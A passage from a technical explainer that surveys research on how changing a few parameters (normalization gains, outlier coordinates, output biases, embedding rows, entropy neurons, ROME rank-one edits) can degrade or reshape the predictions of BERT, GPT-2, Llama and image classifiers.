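BERT-base's perplexity rose from about 10 to 93, and RoBERTa's from about 7 to about 2,600. The damaged RoBERTa also replaced words that had not been hidden with unrelated ones. According to the paper's text, changing only 24 numbers raised RoBERTa's loss nearly fourfold, but in the results table the loss is 5.23 with 24 numbers and reaches 7.85 only with 48.

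The damage extended to other tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of sentence-understanding tests, then zeroed the 48 numbers. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. On STS-B, which rates how similar two sentences are, the score fell from 88.8 to 44.7. Zeroing random pairs of coordinates changed no score by more than 1.1 points.

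The two coordinates mainly affect different tasks. Zeroing 308 alone lowered the score on STS-B by 23.4 points but lowered the score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, by only 2.2. Zeroing 381 alone lowered the STS-B score by 4.4 points and the CoLA score by 22.2. Each coordinate also partly compensates for the loss of the other. On SST-2, a test of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, zeroing one coordinate lowered the score by 0.6 points and zeroing the other lowered it by 3.4, but zeroing both lowered it by 20.8. The critical activations in Llama-3.2-1B interact in the same way, but more strongly.

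BERT can recover if it is trained further. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same 48 numbers before fine-tuning instead of after it, the scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower. The model evidently still contained the information that the tasks need, and fine-tuning adjusted it to use that information in another way.

The size of a gain or bias doesn't fully explain the damage. Zeroing the 24 gain-and-bias pairs with the largest gains across BERT-base gave a loss of 2.74, and zeroing the 24 pairs with the largest biases gave 3.42. Both are below the 4.53 from zeroing the outlier coordinates, although the sets probably overlap. The outliers do more harm because they sit at the same coordinates across layers. Zeroing them in only the first layer or only the last hardly mattered, and the loss grew as the experimenters zeroed them in more layers.

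GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so each of its layers ends with the feed-forward block's output rather than a normalization. To remove one coordinate there, Kovaleva and colleagues had to zero a row of weights in every layer, about 185,000 weights or 0.024% of the version they used. Removing one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six raised perplexity more than 300-fold. A similar operation on the stream in BERT-base takes only 24 numbers, because each of its layers ends with a normalization.

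### Why BERT has outlier coordinates

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs. Setting the 48 numbers to zero lowered average MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while zeroing two random coordinates left it at 84.5%. They then looked for a link to how often each token appears in the training text.

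On 200,000 Wikipedia sentences with hidden words, the damaged BERT-base predicted common tokens more often than the intact model did, and rare ones less often. In the intact model, the size of the activations at coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with token frequency far more strongly than at random coordinates. For 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where zeroing the gain and bias did the most harm. For 308, it was strongest in the early layers, but the harm to word prediction grew towards the last ones. Token frequency alone therefore can't explain why both coordinates matter.

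Zeroing the outliers also changed attention. In the tenth layer of BERT-base, many heads attend mainly to punctuation and to the special markers at the start and end of the text, which act as attention sinks. This pattern disappeared without the outliers in the example that Puccetti and colleagues plotted.

Other kinds of transformer give mixed support. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein-sequence model or an audio model, and suggest this is because both have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But an image transformer did have outliers, and removing its two outlier coordinates lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, but barely changed it on CIFAR-10. An image model has no vocabulary of common and rare words, so at least some outliers must arise in another way. All this evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to train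 a model on text with more even token frequencies and see whether outliers still form.

Outliers are also linked to token frequency in models other than BERT. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* describes outlier coordinates in the last layer of modern language models that favour frequent tokens. Removing these outliers should make frequent tokens less likely, whereas removing BERT's made them more likely, so the two kinds probably have different functions.

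BERT's outliers also differ from massive activations, which appear on very few tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found unusually large values at BERT's outlier coordinates on up to 95% of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 coordinates in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B whose values are large on many tokens, and none of these coordinates has a massive activation.

### One gain in Llama-2-13B

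Resetting a single gain can ruin a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed individual gains in the normalization before Llama-2-13B's second attention block (layer 1, counting from zero) and measured perplexity on Chinese text. They either reset the gain to 1, its value before training, or multiplied it by ten. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), also reports results for layer 0.

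| Layer | Coordinate | Reset to 1 | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2100 | 5.866 | 5.866 |
| 1 | 2100 | 83,224 | 4,363 |
| 1 | 2800 | 5.860 | 5.859 |
| 1 | 4200 | 5.858 | 5.864 |

Multiplying the critical gain by four raised the model's perplexity from 5.865 to 258. The damaged model continued a sentence about the location of Fudan University with fragments such as "tet" and "tete".

Neither paper gives the trained value of this gain, but the results suggest that it is small. Multiplying the gain by four raised perplexity, multiplying it by ten raised perplexity more, and resetting it to 1 raised perplexity the most. If the damage grows steadily with the gain, resetting it to 1 must have multiplied it by more than ten, so training had reduced it to less than about 0.1. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports something similar in other models. When a coordinate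 is large on nearly all tokens, it shrinks the other coordinates during normalization, and the normalization layer then immediately scales it down.

Coordinate 2100 is one of the two that carry Llama-2-13B's massive activations, but those activations first appear in the output of the fourth layer, and the critical gain is in the second. The change therefore can't damage the model simply by enlarging them. More likely, it distorts the second attention block's output, which gives the wrong input to the later blocks that produce or use the massive activations. Losing these activations could account for much of the damage, since zeroing them is also enough to ruin this model. Measuring them with the gain reset would show whether they are lost.

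### Training only the gains and biases

In the experiments so far, researchers changed a chosen gain by hand. Training can also damage a model, even when it updates only the gains and biases. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers that keep learning while in use.

A classifier trained on clean photographs does much worse on blurred or noisy ones. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a way to adapt a BatchNorm classifier to such images without any labels. For each batch of new images, their method, also called Tent, does two things. It recomputes the means and standard deviations from the batch and discards the stored ones. It then adjusts the gains and biases, which are less than 1% of the parameters, to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

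H = − Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of class c. Entropy measures uncertainty, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have only 0.11. Confident predictions are more often right, so Wang and colleagues used low entropy as a substitute for correct answers. *MixTTA* (2026) explains that Tent freezes all the other weights to avoid overfitting and collapse.

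Tent worked well on short tests. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, the unadapted classifier had an error rate of 40.8% at the highest severity. Recomputing the normalization statistics lowered it to 17.3%, and also training the gains and biases lowered it to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. Wang and colleagues also reported that Tent raised the error rate of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers.

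### Collapse over long runs

These tests reset Tent to the original model for each type of corruption. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without resets. They built a benchmark in which two corruptions fade in and out, as fog might turn into rain, while the difficulty stays constant. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. They ran each method 27 times, nine at each of three difficulties, on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The table gives the average accuracy.

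| Method | What it changes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | Means and standard deviations | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | Statistics, gains and biases | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | As Tent, but skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | As ETA, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
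| RDumb | As ETA, with a return to the original weights every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent did far worse than the classifier it was supposed to improve. Recomputing the statistics alone did no harm, so the damage came from training the gains and biases. Training them can still help, as the last two rows show. RDumb and ETA use the same kind of objective on the same parameters, but periodically returning to the original weights raised accuracy on the medium runs from 1.1% to 38.9%.

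The objective allows the collapse because a classifier that assigns every image to one class with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues knew that a single prediction can always reach this minimum, and relied on sharing the gains and biases across a batch to prevent it. But a change to these shared parameters can push the whole batch towards the same class.

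In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted a ResNet-50 with GroupNorm, which normalizes groups of channels within a single image and therefore doesn't depend on the batch. On severely noisy images, the model ended up predicting the same class for every image. The gradients first grew very large and then shrank rapidly. They conclude that a few noisy images with large gradients disrupt the adaptation. The later fall in the gradients fits the objective of reducing entropy, because a model that is certain about every image has almost no entropy left to reduce, so further adaptation doesn't correct it.

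BatchNorm adds another source of instability because it estimates the mean and standard deviation poorly from batches that are small, mix several corruptions, or consist mostly of one class. Niu and colleagues found that models with GroupNorm or LayerNorm adapted more stably on such batches, though they could still collapse.

Press and colleagues also studied a toy model, a BatchNorm layer followed by one matrix, trained with Tent's objective. Depending on the noise in the data, the model either adapted well and stayed accurate or improved at first and then collapsed. The size of the weights kept growing during training in both this model and a real classifier. In the classifier, the weights grew rapidly only after accuracy had collapsed, so the distance they moved would have been a poor warning of the collapse.

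Whether a test reveals the damage depends on its length and difficulty. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse for Tent, EATA or recomputed statistics over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C. That stream has only ten classes and is several hundred times shorter than the runs in the benchmark by Press and colleagues, who found that even 750,000 images could be too few. On an older benchmark of that length, ETA scored 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model, and showed no sign of the collapse seen in the longer runs. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) also concludes that continually updating the gains and biases leads to overfitting that harms later tasks.

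### What separates useful updates from ruinous ones

Training only normalization parameters can also work well. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained image classifiers this way, leaving all other weights at their random starting values. Their deepest networks reached about 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) found that tuning only the normalization layers in a language model's attention blocks gave strong results when adapting it to work with images.

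Both of these projects trained on examples with correct answers. If an update had made the model give the same answer to everything, the loss would have risen and the next update would have worked against the change. Tent's objective rewards that mistake, so errors can accumulate over a long run. In the experiments by Press and colleagues, ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then slowly declined. Resetting the model to its original weights every 1,000 batches keeps most of the benefit and removes the accumulated error.

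Limiting how far the weights move from their original values helps less reliably. EATA's penalty on this distance prevented collapse in ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, which uses LayerNorm, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium runs, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty didn't help. RDumb scored 50.2% with the same transformer.

The effect of changing a gain also depends on its position, in both BERT and Llama. In Llama-2-13B, a tenfold change to the gain at coordinate 2800 has no effect, while a fourfold change at coordinate 2100 destroys the model. These tests changed one gain in a finished model, so the other gains and weights could not adjust. Parameters can adjust during training, as BERT's did when the experimenters zeroed its outliers before fine-tuning.

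### How the final normalization sets the model's confidence

The last normalization in a pre-norm model has a special role because only the output matrix follows it. With RMSNorm, the logit of token t is

z(t) = Σ W(k,t) γ(k) x(k) / r

where W(k,t) is the entry of the output matrix for coordinate k and token t. If every γ(k) is multiplied by the same number c, every logit is multiplied by c too. Earlier, scores of 2, 1 and 0 became shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the gains turns the scores into 4, 2 and 0 and the shares into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving them gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the tokens never changes, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes exactly the same text. Only its confidence changes.

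The final normalization layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 gains. Doubling all of them has the same effect as doubling the whole output matrix, which has 4,096 × 32,000 = 131 million weights. Setting them all to zero makes every logit zero, so every token becomes equally likely and perplexity is 32,000.

The formula for small updates applies here in a simple form. For a common change in scale, the Fisher information is the variance of the logits, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

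KL ≈ ½ (c − 1)² · Var(z)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 0.42, so raising all the gains by 10% gives a KL of about 0.002 nats. Doubling them gives 0.21 nats by the formula and 0.16 by exact calculation. The variance is larger when the model splits its probability between tokens with very different logits, and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

Scaling up the gains and biases together is also an easy way to reduce entropy without improving predictions. In the toy model that Press and colleagues studied, the BatchNorm layer feeds directly into the output matrix, so larger gains and biases lower Tent's loss by making the model more confident in whatever class it already prefers.

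The model's confidence can change even if the final gains stay the same, because normalization divides by the length of the residual stream. Suppose that length is 100, and a late block adds 173 to a coordinate that was zero and has almost no direct effect on the logits. The length rises to about 200, so every logit falls to about half its former value. A weight that causes such an addition can lower the model's confidence in every prediction without favouring any particular token.

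## Token embeddings and the output layer

The final normalization scales the logits of all tokens together. The embedding and output matrices have separate weights for each token, and changing one token's weights can affect only some predictions or all of them, depending on the matrix.

### Three ways to edit one token

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model described at the start, each token has a row of 2,048 weights in the embedding matrix and another 2,048 in the output matrix. Researchers usually call the second set the token's output row, although it is a column in the layout used above. Some models, such as BERT and GPT-J, also have an output bias for each token, a single learned number that the model adds to the token's logit.

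Changing an input row changes the starting value of the residual stream wherever that token occurs. Attention can carry the change to later tokens, so one occurrence may affect the rest of the text. If the token doesn't occur, the model's output doesn't change. If commas make up 4% of tokens and fall at random, editing the comma's row affects about 98% of 100-token passages. Editing the row of a token that occurs once in a million tokens affects about 0.01% of them.

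The output row and bias of token t are used at every position, whether or not t occurs in the text:

z(t) = w(t)·h + b(t)

Here h is the normalized final vector, w(t) is the output row and b(t) is the bias. Adding 10 to b(t) raises the token's logit by 10 everywhere. Softmax then takes probability from all the other tokens. If the token's probability was p and its logit rises by δ, the new probability is

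p′ = p e^δ / (1 − p + p e^δ)

and the probability of every other token is divided by the same denominator. For p = 0.001 and δ = 10, e^δ is about 22,026, so the top is 22.03, the denominator is 23.03 and the new probability is 0.96. A token that had a probability of 0.9 now has 0.04. If the edited token started at 0.001 everywhere, perplexity on a text that doesn't contain it would rise 23-fold, and the model would write almost nothing else. This edit changes one number.

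The effect depends on the direction of the change and the token's starting probability. The KL is log(1 − p + p e^δ) − pδ, which gives 3.13 nats in this example, while the small-update approximation gives only 0.05. Lowering the logit by 10 gives 0.009 nats, because the model rarely produced the token anyway. If the token started at one in a million, raising its logit by 10 would bring its probability to only about 2%, for a KL of 0.02 nats, but it would still appear about 20 times in an answer of 1,000 tokens. In a real model the starting probability varies with the context, so the same bias has the largest effect where the token was already plausible.

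Such changes can also be useful. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, wrote three rules by hand to make Llama-2-7B answer requests. One rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every position, which is the same as adding 15 output biases. It strongly suppresses words such as "I" and "We" because the base model often used them to begin a mistaken refusal. Another rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, and the third penalizes tokens the model has already used.

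A language model then compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B. An equally good model would have won 50% of the comparisons. The base model won 2.4%, and the model with all three rules won 24.4%. Without the 15 fixed changes, the model won 16.3%, so those changes added about eight percentage points on top of the other rules.

### How an output row can act as a bias

Llama has no output biases, but changing an output row in the right direction has almost the same effect. If v is the change to the row, the logit changes by v·h. Let m be the average of h over many positions, and choose

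v = (a / |m|²) m

where |m| is the length of m. The logit then changes by a × (m·h) / |m|², which averages exactly a. If the final vectors all have a similar component along m, the change is close to a at every position.

For example, suppose the final vectors at four positions are (10, 1), (10, −1), (9, 3) and (11, −3), so their mean m is (10, 0). Adding (1, 0) to a token's output row raises its logit by 10, 10, 9 and 11. Adding (0, 1) instead changes the logit by 1, −1, 3 and −3, which average zero. Both edits change one weight by 1, but only the first acts as a bias.

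In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) derived a similar relation, in which the logarithm of a token's average probability should be roughly a linear function of its output row, with the average final vector giving the slopes. In four models with between 137 million and 6 billion parameters, a fitted linear function explained 86% to 89% of the variation between tokens and relied on only a few coordinates.

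They then used the fitted slopes to edit the output rows of 10 randomly chosen tokens, aiming to multiply or divide each token's average probability by up to 20. In GPT-2, the result typically missed the target by a factor of about 1.2 on both Wikipedia text and books. The typical miss was a factor of about 1.3 in GPT-J on other Wikipedia text, and about 1.8 in GPT-2 XL. The relative probabilities of the other tokens barely changed (KL divergence below 0.000001).

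The softmax formula predicts this null result. Most randomly chosen tokens are rare. The average probability across the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary is about 0.00002, and multiplying that by 20 takes only 0.04% of the probability from the other tokens. The experiment confirms that a row edit can act as a bias, but the edits were too small to cause the kind of takeover in the example above.

Cho and colleagues also found that they could zero more than 30% of the output matrix's coordinates with little effect on the predictions. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, that is over 11 million weights.

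### Removing the biases a model has learned

The bias vector b in the final normalization also acts as a set of output biases. The model adds b to every final vector, so each token's logit always includes w(t)·b. In GPT-2 small, b has only 768 learned numbers, but it adds a constant to the logit of each of the 50,257 tokens.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi et al. (2023) set this vector to zero in four sizes of GPT-2.

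| Model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Without the bias, the models predicted common words less often and rare words more often. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training data. Removing the bias raised it from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.17 in the two largest models. Kobayashi and colleagues leave open why the bias matters less in larger models. Larger models may hold frequency information elsewhere, for example in the part of the average final vector that doesn't come from the bias. Cho and colleagues found the link between output rows and token probability in GPT-2 XL too, which fits this explanation.

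BERT has both kinds of bias. In BERT-base, removing the output biases, one for every token in the vocabulary, raised the KL to word frequencies only from 0.20 to 0.23. Removing the 768 biases of the normalization just before the output matrix raised it to 0.39. The smaller group of parameters had the larger effect, although both groups add a constant to the logits.

### When one row has both jobs

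Many models use the same matrix for the embeddings and the output layer, which is called weight tying. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 tie the two, while DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 keep them separate. Alibaba ties them in the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and separates them in those with 8 billion or more. Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. In Pythia-70M, which doesn't tie them, the two matrices hold 73.4% of all parameters.

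In a tied model, an edit meant to change how the model reads a token also changes how readily it writes that token. As an invented example, suppose the average final vector has a length of 50, and someone changes a row of the shared matrix by adding a vector of length 2 that has a cosine of only 0.1 with it. The token's logit then rises by an average of 2 × 50 × 0.1 = 10. An edit that would affect only texts containing the token in an untied model could therefore affect every text in a tied one.

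GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL use the same matrix for token embeddings and the output layer, so the edits by Cho and colleagues changed input rows as well as output rows. They saw little damage, but their test texts rarely contain a randomly chosen token, so the experiment gave little evidence about how the edits affected the model when those tokens appeared in its input.

The output role seems to influence a tied matrix more than the input role does. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), Lopardo, Harish and colleagues compared a tied OLMo-1B with a later version that has separate matrices. They fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices, since separately trained models use their coordinates differently, and then measured the cosine similarity between each token's rows. The average similarity was 0.719 between the tied matrix and the separate output matrix,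 and 0.525 between the tied matrix and the separate input matrix. The two models had different training data, which may explain part of the difference.

They traced this to the gradients early in training. After 20,000 steps, the output matrix in the untied OLMo-1B had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with its random starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. Enlarging the gradients from the input side made the tied matrix less like an output matrix, which supports this explanation.

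Separate embedding and output matrices don't always improve a small model. *onóna* (2026) reports that giving a 142-million-parameter model a separate output matrix, with one new weight for every entry of the embedding table, left its final loss 0.009 nats higher than the tied model's, which is about 0.9% higher perplexity.

### Tokens that training rarely uses

Input and output rows also differ in how often training updates them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output row of token r is

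Σ (p(r) − 1) h + Σ p(r) h

where p(r) is the probability the model gives to r. The first sum is over positions where r is the correct next token, and the second is over all other positions. Training moves the row against the gradient, towards the final vectors in the first sum and away from those in the second. A token that never occurs gets only the second kind of update. Its output row moves away from the average final vector, which lowers its logit everywhere.

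In an untied model, a token's input row gets a gradient only when the token occurs. Otherwise the row stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if weight decay applies. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used both effects to find under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. Land and Bartolo looked for input rows with small norms in untied models, and for output rows that resemble those of known unused tokens in tied ones. They then asked the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

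The check confirmed 20 tokens in Llama-2-7B, 556 in Llama-3-8B and 3,161 in Gemma-2B. In the OLMo model, Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens. An important cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text, had only 10. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". Such tokens can lead to invented or garbled output when they appear in a prompt, but as inputs they have no effect on the many texts that don't contain them.

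Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text while keeping the embedding rows of the rarest 20% of the vocabulary at their starting values. This raised perplexity on the rare tokens from 814 to 3,018, but total perplexity only from 20.77 to 20.78. Perplexity on the frequent tokens improved slightly, from 16.58 to 16.48. A test of overall perplexity would therefore not reveal that a fifth of the vocabulary's rows had not been trained.

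They also switched off parts of the gradient. Some updates push the output rows of rare tokens away from the final vectors of more common tokens. With these updates off, perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times lower than with only the pushes from other rare tokens off. Total perplexity again hardly changed. Updates from texts that don't contain a rare token can therefore do much of the damage to its output row.

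There is less evidence on input rows. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours in the embedding space and found that the model's internal vectors moved further for rare words than for common ones. In an untied model, this has the same effect on that text as overwriting one input row with another. The result suggests that a rare token's row may matter more each time it is used, though rare tokens are used far less often. Rare tokens also have less similar neighbours, so replacing them was a larger change.

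Nobody seems to have compared the damage from editing the input rows of frequent and rare tokens by the same amount, one row at a time. The beginning-of-sequence token would be an especially interesting case because many models use its row in every text. In Llama-2-7B, though, much of that row may be replaceable, since almost any token produces a spike when it comes first.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

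Developers often add tokens to a trained model, for example to write a new language in fewer pieces. *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models* (2024) explains that if the other weights are unchanged, the final vector for an old text stays the same, but the new output rows increase the softmax denominator. This lowers the probability of every old token. If 60,000 new tokens each add 0.001% of the old total, the denominator and the perplexity on old text both rise by 60%. The paper counts the starting values for the new rows as good if the most likely next token for old text stays the same.

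Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, expanded the vocabulary of an 8.3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with tied embeddings from about 64,000 to 125,000 tokens. They copied the embedding rows of the 63,151 tokens that carried over and set each of the 61,866 new rows to the average of the rows for its pieces in the old vocabulary. A new token's logit is then the average of its pieces' logits, so it can't be higher than the highest of them, and the most likely token can't change for the same final vector.

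The average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9. The model now received many texts in unfamiliar pieces, which probably explains most of the fall. On Arabic multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 32.9%. Training only the new rows, with everything else frozen, recovered 4.8 of the 5.8 points lost on the eight-benchmark average.

Smith and colleagues also tried training all the rows in this stage, including the copied ones, again with the rest of the model frozen.

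| Test | New rows trained | All rows trained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| MMLU in other languages | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 60.5 | 44.3 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Share of texts without repetitive loops | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The extra training roughly doubled the number of trained rows, and the model almost lost its ability to write code. Its multiple-choice scores, which depend only on how the options rank, stayed the same or improved. Smith and colleagues suggest that the copied rows already fitted the frozen part of the model and drifted away from it, but didn't test this directly.

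The training text may also have contributed. It was weighted towards languages that the old tokenizer handled poorly, and it updated every copied output row, including rows for tokens that rarely occur in it. In a later stage that trained the whole model, a mostly English mixture produced a similar failure. MATH500 fell to 27.0, compared with 61.8 for a balanced mixture, while MMLU was about the same. An unsuitable mixture can therefore do this kind of damage even when no parameters are frozen. It is unclear why mostly English training would lower scores on an English mathematics test.

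No one seems to have run the opposite experiment, freezing the embeddings and training the rest, on a model of this size. LoRA often leaves the embedding and output matrices frozen, as in the OLMo-1B runs by Subramanian and colleagues, but those runs can't isolate the effect of freezing them. The closest evidence comes from the small model with frozen rare rows, but its other rows were still being trained.

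### Neurons that change every logit

The last feed-forward block can also change all of a model's logits at once. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies this block's neurons, which are its intermediate values. It focuses on entropy neurons, which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model ranks highest.

These neurons write to directions in the residual stream that have hardly any direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional stream, which the output matrix maps to 50,257 logits. Writing to them lengthens the stream vector, so the final normalization scales down the rest of the vector and the model becomes less confident.

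To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average value and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They repeated this with the normalization's divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor held fixed, so most of their effect came through the normalization. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B.

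Fixing a neuron at its average is the same as zeroing its 768 output weights and adjusting the block's 768 biases, which together make up about 0.001% of GPT-2 small's parameters. The effect depends on the text. The model becomes very confident about the next token on passages that repeat an earlier sequence. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its usual average on such passages reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. This neuron normally raises the loss slightly when the model's confident prediction is right and limits the loss when the prediction is wrong.

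On more ordinary text the effects are smaller. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. A perplexity test could easily miss the change in confidence. Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why post-training changes a model's confidence, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after it.

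Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They act like output biases whose strength the model can adjust for each context, whereas the bias in GPT-2's final normalization is the same everywhere. When one such neuron in Pythia-410M is active, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings the predictions closer to the real token frequencies. The model therefore seems to predict common tokens too often on average.

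## Rank-one changes to a single weight matrix

An output bias adds a fixed amount to one token's logit at every position. A rank-one update to a matrix inside the model can add a fixed vector to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the input. If x is the vector that the matrix W multiplies, updating W by u vᵀ gives

(W + u vᵀ) x = W x + (v·x) u

The update adds a multiple of the same vector u for every input x. The multiple is v·x, which measures how well x matches the key direction v. The update affects more tokens when more of them match v, and its effect on a token is larger when (v·x)u is longer relative to the vector it is added to.

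Suppose v·x is 1 for the last token of one person's name and 0.01 for every other token. If u has length 5, the update adds a vector of length 5 at that token and 0.05 elsewhere, which is probably harmless. If u has length 5,000, the update still has rank one and alters the same weights, but it adds a vector of length 50 at every other token.

Zeroing Llama-7B's super weight is also a rank-one update. Its v is nonzero only at position 7003 and its u only at coordinate 3968, so the update has the largest effect at the few tokens where intermediate number 7003 is extreme.

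### How ROME rewrites one fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a single fact in a trained model, for example so that it places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves such facts. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the run without noise. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward block's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention block.

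ROME therefore edits the down projection W of one feed-forward block in the middle of the model. It treats W as a lookup table that turns a key into a value. The key k is the vector of intermediate numbers at the subject's last token, averaged over texts in which different random words come before the subject. The new value t is an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer. Meng and colleagues find t by optimization, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

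W′ = W + (t − W k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)·k)

Entry (i, j) of C is the average product of intermediate numbers i and j over a sample of Wikipedia text. In the notation above, u is t − W k, the change the edit must make to the matrix's output at the subject, and v is C⁻¹k divided by the denominator. The division makes v·k equal 1, so W′k equals t.

The matrix C limits how much the change affects other tokens. For example, suppose x has two entries, and ordinary tokens have x = (10, 1) or (10, −1) equally often. C is then diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. Let the subject's key be (10, 5), which differs from ordinary tokens only in the second entry. Without C, v would be (10, 5) / 125, and ordinary tokens would get 0.84 or 0.76 of the change meant for the subject. With C, C⁻¹k is (0.1, 5) and the denominator is 0.1 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 26. Ordinary tokens then get 0.23 or −0.15 of the change, which average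 close to zero.

### One edit that ruins a model

ROME put the new answer into GPT-2 XL 99.8% of the time on a standard set of 10,000 questions, but a small fraction of edits destroy the model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ROME on three models using CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the original model and counted it as a collapse if perplexity on 50 sentences rose above 1,000.

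| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Original perplexity | Perplexity after the worst edit | LAMBADA accuracy, original and after the worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68.4 | 179,838 | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50.3 | 184,391 | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37.3 | 7,751 | 68.1% → 0.1% |

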